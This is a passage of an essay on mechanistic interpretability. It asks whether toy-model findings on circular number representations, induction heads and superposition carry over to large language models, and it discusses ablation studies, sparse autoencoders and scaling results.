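The representation carried over best from the toy network to larger models. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) compared language models from different families and found that their number representations have the same dominant periods. The toy network gave researchers a good idea of what to look for in the larger models, and the patching experiments confirm that GPT-J uses this representation.

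Even so, the toy network did not predict the details. Step sizes vary between toy networks and have no obvious meaning, while the periods in language models are 2, 5, 10 and 100, which reflect how we write numbers. Language models also represent the size of a number along a line, which would help little with arithmetic that wraps around.

Language models are clearly wired differently from the Clock. In the Clock as Nanda and colleagues described it, attention does the multiplication. In GPT-J, attention mostly moves information to the final token, and the MLPs do the adding. Nikankin and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama3-8B, as did *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) in its own experiments. This makes language models more like the Pizza, where attention only averages and the neurons do the remaining computation. The similarity does not show that they use the Pizza,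 but it is a reason to be careful about calling their method the Clock.

### Why the representation recurs

In biology, convergent evolution occurs when unrelated species develop the same trait because they face the same pressures. Vertebrates and octopuses, for example, evolved eyes separately. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) applies the idea to number representations and examines which pressures produce them.

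They began with a test used in many earlier studies, looking for strong signals at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. Every language model they examined had these signals, including some that are not transformers. So did much older systems that only assign a vector to each word. Even a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text had them, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A list of counts cannot add, so the signals alone are no evidence that a network has learned anything about arithmetic.

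Fu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. They checked whether a simple classifier could work out a number's remainder from its vector, and scored it from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For remainders after dividing by 10, a transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance, although it was trained on the same text and had a stronger periodic signal. This can happen because the signal shows only that numbers with different last digits have different vectors on average. If the vectors for numbers with the same last digit are widely scattered, the groups overlap and the classifier can't separate them.

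They then changed the training text to see what the stricter property depends on. When they swapped the numbers in one passage with those in another, so that they no longer fitted the surrounding words, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance. The periodic signals survived both changes. Among existing models, the stricter property held from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, so size does not seem to matter much once the other conditions are right.

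How a model splits numbers into tokens can affect the representations it learns. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into blocks of three, every network learned clear circular representations. Each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so this task contains modular addition. When sums went up to 999 and every number was one token, the representations differed between random seeds and training methods. This second task looks much more like the toy network's task, but it does not involve remainders, and the toy result did not hold for it.

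These experiments identify some of the governing quantities that a scale-model theory of networks would need. For circles in number representations, these include the tokens, the text around the numbers and the type of network. The quantities might be quite different for another mechanism.

### The cost of a vague description

Whenever a finding about addition fails to carry over to another network, someone can still claim a match by describing the mechanism more loosely. Two networks that don't share the Clock algorithm may share the approximate remainder theorem. If they don't share that, they may both place numbers on circles, or at least have periodic signals. Looser descriptions are more likely to match, but we learn less about the target network from them.

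The Bayesian model of analogue experiments shows how the strictness of a description affects the evidence. Suppose again that X, the claim that training produces mechanism *m* in both kinds of network, is as likely to be true as false. For a loose description, the target might have *m* with probability 0.95 if X is true and 0.90 if it is false. Before any experiment, the probability that the target has *m* is 0.925, and no number of successful surrogates can raise it above 0.95. For a strict description, the two probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.02. The probability that the target has *m* then starts at 0.16, and successful surrogates could raise it to almost 0.30. These numbers are invented, but in general, finding that a surrogate fits a description is hardly evidence when nearly every network would fit it anyway.

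A loose description also supports fewer predictions. If a model uses the Pizza algorithm on a single circle, it should have trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of that circle. If it uses a lookup table for last digits, damaging the entry for 6 + 9 should spoil sums such as 36 + 59 and 46 + 29 but leave most others alone. If it adds by rotation, damaging a circle should affect many more sums. We could not predict any of these errors if we knew only that the model represents numbers periodically.

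Still, the strictest description isn't always best. An exact list of heads and neurons would not carry over even between two copies of the same model trained from different random seeds. Changing a number that a model is adding requires knowing only how the model represents it, as the patching experiments in GPT-J show. Predicting the model's mistakes requires knowing its algorithm, and disabling its arithmetic requires knowing its wiring.

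Researchers need to choose the description before they look at the target, because otherwise they can keep loosening it until something matches and report a success under the original name. "Clock" has already become ambiguous in this way. Nanda and colleagues described a network that multiplies sines and cosines. Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments support a weaker claim, that language models turn periodic representations of two numbers into a periodic representation of their sum. The Pizza would also fit that description.

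## Do induction heads found in small models explain what large models do?

Researchers first described induction heads in transformers with two layers and no MLPs, then argued that the same heads explain in-context learning in much larger models. Unlike "Clock", the term "induction head" has a definition that anyone with access to a model's activations can test. Researchers have therefore been able to check separately whether large models contain induction heads and whether these heads account for most of the models' in-context learning.

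### How an induction head works

Suppose a model splits the surname Dursley into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The name has appeared once, the text has now reached a second "D", and the model has to predict the next token. Two attention heads in different layers do this together:

1. **Mark each token with the one before it.** A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next. The vector for the first "urs" now also records that "D" came before it.
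2. **Find the match.** At the second "D", the induction head attends to positions that record a preceding "D". This leads it to the first "urs".
3. **Copy.** The induction head raises the score of the token it attends to, so the model predicts "urs".

The same steps then produce "ley". They work for any tokens, including a name that did not appear in the model's training data. They normally require two layers, because a single head can compare two tokens but has no information about what came before either one.

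*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by what they do when a model is given a random sequence of tokens twice. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). Different mechanisms can meet this definition. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 also has induction heads that work another way, in which an earlier head finds the position where the current token previously appeared and the induction head attends to the position after it.

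### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. In a few-shot test, the prompt contains worked examples followed by an unfinished one, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the researcher counts how often the model completes the last one correctly. The other measure is how much lower the model's loss is on the 500th token of ordinary text than on the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call this the token-loss difference.

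Olsson and colleagues chose the token-loss difference because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. In their trained models it was about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), so the models gave the right token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

### The case made in 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly and early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. The change left a visible bump in the loss curve.

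"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also tested an altered architecture in which a single head could use the preceding token. One-layer models normally develop neither induction heads nor much in-context learning, but with this alteration they showed the abrupt improvement in in-context learning that deeper models show during training. Two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. The paper measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between early and late tokens, and ablations in small models without MLPs showed that almost all of this difference came from induction heads.

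Some induction heads also did more than copy. One in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category in an invented labelling task.

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for three classes of model:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
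|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grades fall because ablations become harder to interpret and are then missing for the full-scale models. Removing a head from a model without MLPs shows what that head contributed, because the heads' contributions to the output are very nearly additive. If the model has MLPs, removing a head can also disrupt later neurons that had little to do with it. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, because the compute needed for a complete set grows faster than model size.

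### The continuity argument

To reach the large models, they relied partly on continuity across size. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In small transformers, induction heads account for most in-context learning.
2. Small and large transformers look alike on all the measurements available for both.
3. If the mechanism changed with size, some measurement would show it.
4. Therefore induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers too.

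Olsson and colleagues rated this as an argument by analogy, and warned that large models sometimes behave very differently from small ones.

The claim about small transformers is well supported for those without MLPs, but frontier models have MLPs. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared induction heads with MLPs in small open models. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, ablating the top induction head changed a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the MLP in the same layer changed it by 2.16.

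Small and large transformers do resemble each other, but less closely than the matching curves suggest. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues began to find heads that pass the prefix-matching test but lower the score of the token they attend to. Although the 0.4-nat gain from later context is constant across model sizes, large models predict better at every position and gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens.

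As in Trott's experiment, the similar timing may partly reflect shared data, since the full-scale models all saw the same text in the same order. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied batch size, context length and the amount of repetition in the text to see how each affects when the heads form. In runs of a billion tokens, no induction heads emerged when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. Models that share these settings could form induction heads at the same time and still rely on them to different degrees.

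The least secure premise is that a change of mechanism would show up in the measurements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying could predict 30% of the tokens in a text and lowers the loss on those tokens by 1.2 nats, which contributes 0.36 nats to the average, and that everything else the model learns from context contributes 0.04. If a larger model were twice as good at everything else, the token-loss difference would rise only from 0.40 to 0.44. A large change in few-shot ability could therefore barely affect the measurement. Olsson and colleagues themselves noted that, because large models have more heads, other mechanisms that span several layers might form during the same period and eventually contribute more than induction heads do.

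### Do large models contain induction heads?

Researchers have found induction heads in models of every size they have tested. *Reading Without a Reader* reports top prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.01. Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and found similar induction scores across sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found that induction heads emerge in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion training tokens. Induction heads need other heads that attend to the preceding token, and Trott saw these at about the same point in training.

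*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence about why these heads form. It compares two models, each with a billion parameters, trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One model's training ignored the loss on every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, compared with only one in the other model.

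After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, while the model with copying suppressed could do so 13.3% of the time. A third model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop was due to the loss of repetition rather than to having fewer tokens to learn from.

Repetition in the training text thus helps determine whether strong induction heads form, and nearly a third of the tokens in this ordinary text collection encouraged copying. Frontier models also learn from text that repeats names, phrases and code, so they very likely contain induction heads, even though the largest model scored in these studies has 13 billion parameters. An unusual form of attention or later training could change that, but a developer could check with one short experiment.

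Some large models are grown from small ones. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) began with a four-layer model and repeatedly duplicated blocks of layers during training until it had 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. They then traced its 12 strongest induction heads back through the copying. Ten descended from two heads that already had high prefix-matching scores in the four-layer model. This descent gives some reason to apply findings about the small model's induction heads to the large one, much as biologists reason from common descent. Their ordinary 3-billion-parameter model also developed induction heads, but it had no small ancestor, so this argument does not apply to it.

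### Do induction heads account for in-context learning?

The conclusion that induction heads account for in-context learning has held up much worse, at least for few-shot tasks. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes other heads that matter for these tasks. When a prompt pairs countries with their capitals, certain heads produce a vector that represents the task itself. Adding this function vector to the model's activations can make it name a country's capital without any examples in the prompt.

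To find function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores. But the scores were correlated, with function-vector heads typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating the top induction heads might also remove some function-vector heads. To avoid this, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

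In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads reduced it a lot. The gap between induction heads and function-vector heads widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so a researcher who studied only that model would have misjudged their relative importance in the larger ones.

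The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. The 2022 hypothesis is therefore better supported for the measure Olsson and colleagues used than for the one most people now mean by in-context learning.

This also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) cites Crosbie and Shutova's finding that removing a small fraction of induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the effect in such experiments to heads with both induction and function-vector properties. Their control is imperfect, because the function-vector heads that remain after excluding the top 2% of induction heads can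 still have fairly high induction scores.

The small models may have been misleading partly because their training was too short. In Pythia, function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on only about 10 billion. If the timing was similar, training ended before these heads would have developed, so no ablation could have revealed their importance. Olsson and colleagues had said that their case was stronger for the moment when induction heads form than for the end of training.

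#### Are induction heads a stepping stone?

Many function-vector heads in Pythia had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that made the opposite change. They suggested that induction heads might help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and proposed removing induction heads during training to test this.

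The experiment by Şahin and colleagues comes close to this. The model with copying suppressed still developed function-vector heads, and they still mattered for tasks whose answers a model has to produce for itself, such as naming a capital. Across 34 such tasks, this model got 19.5% right and the ordinary model got 20.6%. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the model with copying suppressed got 22.1% and the ordinary model got 15.1%. The ordinary model had evidently got some answers right by copying them from the prompt.

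So few-shot learning of this kind does not depend on the sudden appearance of many induction heads. Şahin and colleagues cannot rule out that a few are necessary, because one strong head remained. The accuracies are also low. Their main comparison used one random seed, though two more seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

Sabry and Belz tried the opposite intervention, mixing short copying exercises into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. This reliably increased induction activity but did not reliably improve few-shot performance. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple function tasks. Ablating the top induction heads still reduced performance more than ablating random ones, but the drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text, so a higher induction score does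 not mean that a model depends more on its induction heads.

#### Size is not the only thing that matters

Even on tasks that suit induction heads, other mechanisms can partly replace them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. With all their induction heads ablated, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still beat chance.

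Kapl and colleagues show that models of the same depth can also differ in how heavily they rely on induction heads. They compared their grown model with an ordinary one and with a "looped" one, which runs some of its layers twice. All three perform 36 layers of computation and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. In all three, ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, while ablating induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But the grown and looped models relied more heavily on induction heads than the ordinary model did.

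They also ablated 9% of the heads and measured the damage at each position in the text. The damage from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. Induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens in the grown and looped models, but never did in the ordinary model. A researcher who wants to predict how much a frontier model relies on induction heads would therefore need to know both its size and how its developer built up its layers.

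The answer also depends on what counts as an induction head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or phrases by meaning and are responsible for tasks such as word translation. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the ordinary token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The researchers think the concept-level heads may matter more for in-context learning in general.

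Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis allowed for heads that match and copy by similarity, so it would be closer to the truth if concept-level heads counted as induction heads. But their strongest evidence, from ablations in small attention-only models, was about heads they had identified by exact copying, so it gives much less support to a claim about heads that copy meanings.

### Do larger circuits carry over?

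Induction heads are also parts of larger circuits, including the one that Pythia models use for the John-and-Mary task. In that circuit, induction heads help detect that "John" has appeared twice. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group of heads copies the remaining name, "Mary".

Tigges and colleagues followed this circuit through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they tested, they ablated the heads they had identified as responsible for each step and compared the effect with that of ablating every head that could have contributed to that step. The identified heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and those in the final step for more than 70%. These shares stayed fairly stable during training, although the heads performing each step changed.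 One head in the smallest of these models began copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, while other heads took over.

The algorithm was therefore much more consistent across model sizes than the wiring was. The smallest model lacked one type of head that the others used to spot repeated names, and larger models tended to have larger circuits across four simple tasks. All the models also came from one family, Pythia. Heads that suppress repeated words help Pythia with the John-and-Mary task but hinder it in the original GPT-2 circuit. Tigges and colleagues expect that models might agree less on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

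*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, does a harder task, choosing the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The 70-billion version was right 68% of the time, while the 7-billion version was right 26% of the time, about what guessing would give. No smaller Chinchilla model could therefore have stood in for it on this task.

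The standard methods still worked. Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 of the model's more than 5,000 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLP layers together accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. When they patched in the activity of these 45 components from a question with a different answer, the model recovered most of its performance on that question.

When Chinchilla answered multiple-choice questions, its final heads attended to the answer letters. Earlier heads had already gathered information about the right answer at the end of the prompt, and the final heads used it to pick out the matching letter. Research on induction heads had suggested a plausible but incorrect mechanism, in which Chinchilla would mark the text of each answer with the letter before it, much as a previous-token head marks each token, then find the right text and copy its letter.

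Lieberum and colleagues then proposed that these final heads represent something like "the *n*th item in a list". This description worked well when the labels were A, B, C and D. With random letters as labels, it explained only a third to a half of the effect. With numbers, Chinchilla did the task poorly and these heads hardly seemed to contribute.

"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale? Evidence from Multiple Choice Capabilities in Chinchilla" suggests that the smaller models may have failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently difficult. If so, researchers could probably train a small network to answer them. But that network would have seen far more multiple-choice questions than Chinchilla did, and might have learned to answer them differently.

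## Does the toy model of superposition describe real language models?

Researchers can test for an induction head by giving a model a repeated sequence and recording where the head attends. They have no equally direct test for superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions, because nobody has a complete list of any language model's features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account, which is based on a toy network whose features the researchers chose. That account is also the main reason to expect sparse autoencoders to work.

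### How the toy model works

The network's input, *x*, is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Most are 0, meaning that the feature is absent, and the rest are random values between 0 and 1. The network has to reproduce the list after passing it through only *m* dimensions, where *m* is smaller than *n*:

1. **Compress.** The network computes *h* = *Wx*. Each column of the matrix *W* is one feature's direction, so *h* is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value.
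2. **Recover.** It then computes *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). For each feature, *W*ᵀ*h* measures how far *h* extends along that feature's direction, *b* is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the average of Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)², where *I*ᵢ is the importance the researchers assign to feature *i*.

If two features have overlapping directions, activity in one produces a false reading of the other, which is called interference. Without the ReLU, interference would make it pointless to store more than *m* features. The ReLU removes negative false readings, and a slightly negative offset can remove small positive ones too.

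### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two features share a single dimension, with weights 1 and −1 and no offset. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, then *h* is 0.8. Multiplying *h* by the weights gives 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns these into 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is active, with value 0.3, the outputs are 0 and 0.3, which is also correct. Recovery fails only if both are active. With the same values, *h* is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the outputs are 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.3.

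Suppose each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. Both are then active on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of inputs. A network that used the whole dimension for one feature would get the other wrong on 5% of inputs, which is 20 times as often as both are active together.

The same comparison shows that superposition stops being worthwhile when features are active too often. If the two features are equally important and each is active with probability *p*, sharing the dimension gives an average squared error of *p*²/3. Dropping one feature and always guessing its average value gives *p*/3 − *p*²/4, so sharing is better when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16%.

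Each arrangement's error changes smoothly with *p*, but a different arrangement has the lower error on each side of the threshold, so the best weights change abruptly there. Elhage and colleagues saw this kind of sharp change in both their calculations and trained networks.

### Pentagons and tetrahedra

When the network has to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions, what it learns again depends on how often the features are active. If they are always active, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five as a pentagon.

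Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and calculated what share of a dimension each feature had. A feature's share is the squared length of its vector, divided by the sum of the squared overlaps of all the features' vectors, including its own, with that vector's direction. If two features point in opposite directions, each has 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension. The shares clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as 2/3 for a triangle, 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon. The arrangements resemble those of electric charges repelling each other on a sphere, because training pushes the features' directions apart to reduce interference.

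Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model. They considered it very unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks.

### Which assumptions hold in language models?

| Assumption in the toy model | Does it hold in a language model? |
|---|---|
| Each feature is rarely active | Plausibly, since most text has nothing to do with any given topic |
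| There are many more features than dimensions | Plausibly, but nobody can count the features |
| Each feature is a direction | Often, but not always |
| Features occur independently | No, since words such as "December" and "Christmas" occur together |
| Researchers know each feature's importance | No |
| The network only has to reproduce its input | No, it has to predict the next token |
| Training data never run out | Roughly, if developers rarely repeat text |

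Elhage and colleagues tried relaxing some of these assumptions. They showed that a small network can compute absolute values while its features are in superposition, and they experimented with simple correlations between features. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) identified the limitation on data in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, where they point out that the original experiments never allowed the network to overfit.

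Another difference is scale. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) explain in *Emergent phases of superposition* that the regular shapes occur in cases with only a few dimensions and a few active features. They studied the toy model with 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, training dropped some features entirely, even though all were equally useful. Wider networks stored a larger share of the features until, at a critical width, they stored them all.

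The critical width grows in proportion to *E* × log(*n*/*E*), where *E* is the average number of active features. In this example the formula gives about 265, which must still be multiplied by a constant that depends on the data. A network's width divided by this quantity is a candidate dimensionless group, but using it on a frontier model would require knowing both *n* and *E*.

For large networks, the toy model predicts many nearly perpendicular directions rather than pentagons, and researchers can look for the statistical effects of packing so many directions into the same space.

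### Can sparse autoencoders count the features?

The usual evidence for superposition in language models is that researchers can extract far more interpretable features from a model than it has neurons or dimensions. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers have extracted millions of feature directions using sparse autoencoders and similar methods.

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before fitting it, so these totals don't measure how many features a model has. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries 32 times the width of the model, which gave 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. A dictionary with more entries than the model has dimensions is evidence of superposition only if the entries correspond to separate features that the model uses. One way to check is to test whether people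 or other models can interpret the entries.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to untrained copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of what activated each direction the autoencoders found, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated that direction. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Both scored much better than a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

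The random networks' features were simpler. They tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens in every layer, whereas the trained networks' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average score as evidence of learned computation. Because of this difference, they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained models.

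The results also don't show that superposition is absent. A random network may contain it because the network's input does. If an input is *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of features and *D* compresses it, multiplying by any matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, which is the same sparse list in a new compressed form. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. So an autoencoder could correctly find superposed token features in a network that never learned to store any.

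Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem by leaving the language model intact and restricting the autoencoder. In one version they fixed its directions at random values, and in another they let each direction move as long as its cosine with the starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. The second version could still learn a good deal, because up to 0.6 of a direction's length could lie at right angles to where it began. Even so, if a test barely separates random directions from learned ones, a good score on it is poor evidence that the model itself uses the learned ones.

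They also tested autoencoders on artificial data built to contain superposition, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. This was a hard test, because Guo and colleagues' formula gives a critical width of about 100 for these numbers, ignoring the constant factor, so a trained toy network of this width might not have stored every feature. But the task was possible, since the best autoencoder recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

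Sparse autoencoders can score well on networks with no learned features and badly on data with many superposed features. Their results, good or bad, are therefore only weak evidence about whether the toy model describes real language models.

### A scaling law from overlapping directions

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derived a prediction that can be tested without a sparse autoencoder. If a network of width *m* has far more directions than dimensions, even the best arrangement leaves typical overlaps of about 1/√*m* between directions. The error from interference depends on the square of the overlap, so it should fall as 1/*m*, halving when the width doubles.

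If a network instead stores only the most common features, its error comes from the features it drops and depends on how common they are. If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^1.2, the error falls as 1/*m*^0.2, so doubling the width reduces it by only 13%. Liu and colleagues confirmed both patterns in toy networks, using weight decay to control how many features the networks stored. The 1/*m* law held for many distributions of feature frequency, but not when a few features were much more common than the rest. Guo and colleagues later found that it holds only in networks wider than the critical width.

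Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final matrix, which turns the model's last vector into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/*m*. They also fitted a constant plus a term proportional to 1/*m*^*a* to the models' losses, and found *a* = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models implied *a* = 0.88 ± 0.06.

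Even an untrained matrix would pass the test of overlaps, because random directions in *m* dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. Since these models have tens of thousands of tokens but at most several thousand dimensions, some token directions must overlap regardless of training. This is real superposition, but it involves tokens at the output rather than abstract features such as "this passage is sarcastic" in the middle of the model.

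The loss exponent is better evidence, because it could easily have been much lower. The frequency of the *i*-th most common token in text is roughly proportional to 1/*i*, so a network that stored only the most common tokens would improve very slowly with width. An exponent near 0.9 is hard to reconcile with that, but superposition isn't the only possible explanation. Liu and colleagues mention other theories that predict loss proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is width, although they think those theories apply to networks with more capacity than their task needs. Wider models are also usually deeper, so depth may account for some of the improvement, and the toy model doesn't represent depth. Liu and colleagues argue that the losses due to width and depth should be similar in well-proportioned models, but they did not measure the two separately.

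They also expect the main constraint to change as models grow. Beyond about 70 billion parameters, developers have tended to add depth more than width, so limits on computation may come to matter more than limits on storage. The law would then describe frontier models less well than it describes the models used to test it.

### Features that occur together

The toy model treats interference as noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference can be useful if features are correlated. They kept the toy network's design but replaced the artificial features with 10,000 common words, recording which appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text.

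One of their networks could hardly recover the word "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. It did much better on real passages, because the band members' surnames overlapped with "Beatles" and strengthened its reading. Context improved recovery in 81% of the passages that contained the word. The ReLU and a negative offset helped prevent false readings in passages that mentioned related words but not the band.

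Arranging words this way also puts related words near one another. The months formed a circle because January occurs with December and February more often than with August. Researchers had already seen clusters of related features and circles of months in real language models, and the pentagons and opposite pairs of the original toy model do not explain them. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar effect in their own experiments, where correlated features ended up side by side when there was no room to put them at right angles.

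Words in the same network can follow different patterns. In a network with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU, as in the original account. Useful interference was most common when the network had few dimensions or when training included weight decay. Language models meet at least the second condition, since developers commonly train them with weight decay.

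However, circles can also form without superposition. A modular-addition network places numbers on circles even though every pair of numbers occurs equally often in that task. Prieto and colleagues explain that the network's calculation requires the cosine and sine of an angle, and these two quantities form a circle when stored in two dimensions, without any overlap. The network still got 94% of sums right when they kept only the directions for these quantities, but 3% when they removed those directions. To tell whether a circle in a language model is a sign of superposition, researchers need to know if it reflects words that occur together or quantities that the model calculates with.

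All this makes the toy model more realistic, but the networks still only reproduce their input. They resemble language models in having similar shapes, but nobody has shown that the shapes have the same cause.

### Connections that do harm

When features overlap, a connection from one feature to another also affects any features that overlap with the second, whether or not that helps the network. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these side effects interference weights. They trained the toy network twice from different random seeds and found that the useful connections were similar in both runs, but the interference weights were not. A real one-layer language model had shown a similar pattern. The toy network matched the language model best when they stopped training the toy network early. They describe their findings as very preliminary.

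Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then found a clear case in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its most direct path connects every input token to every output token, which makes about 16.8 million connections. They all pass through a 256-dimensional residual stream, and only about 2.1 million parameters determine them, so training cannot set each one independently.

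In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, but other paths usually outweigh it, so it does little damage.

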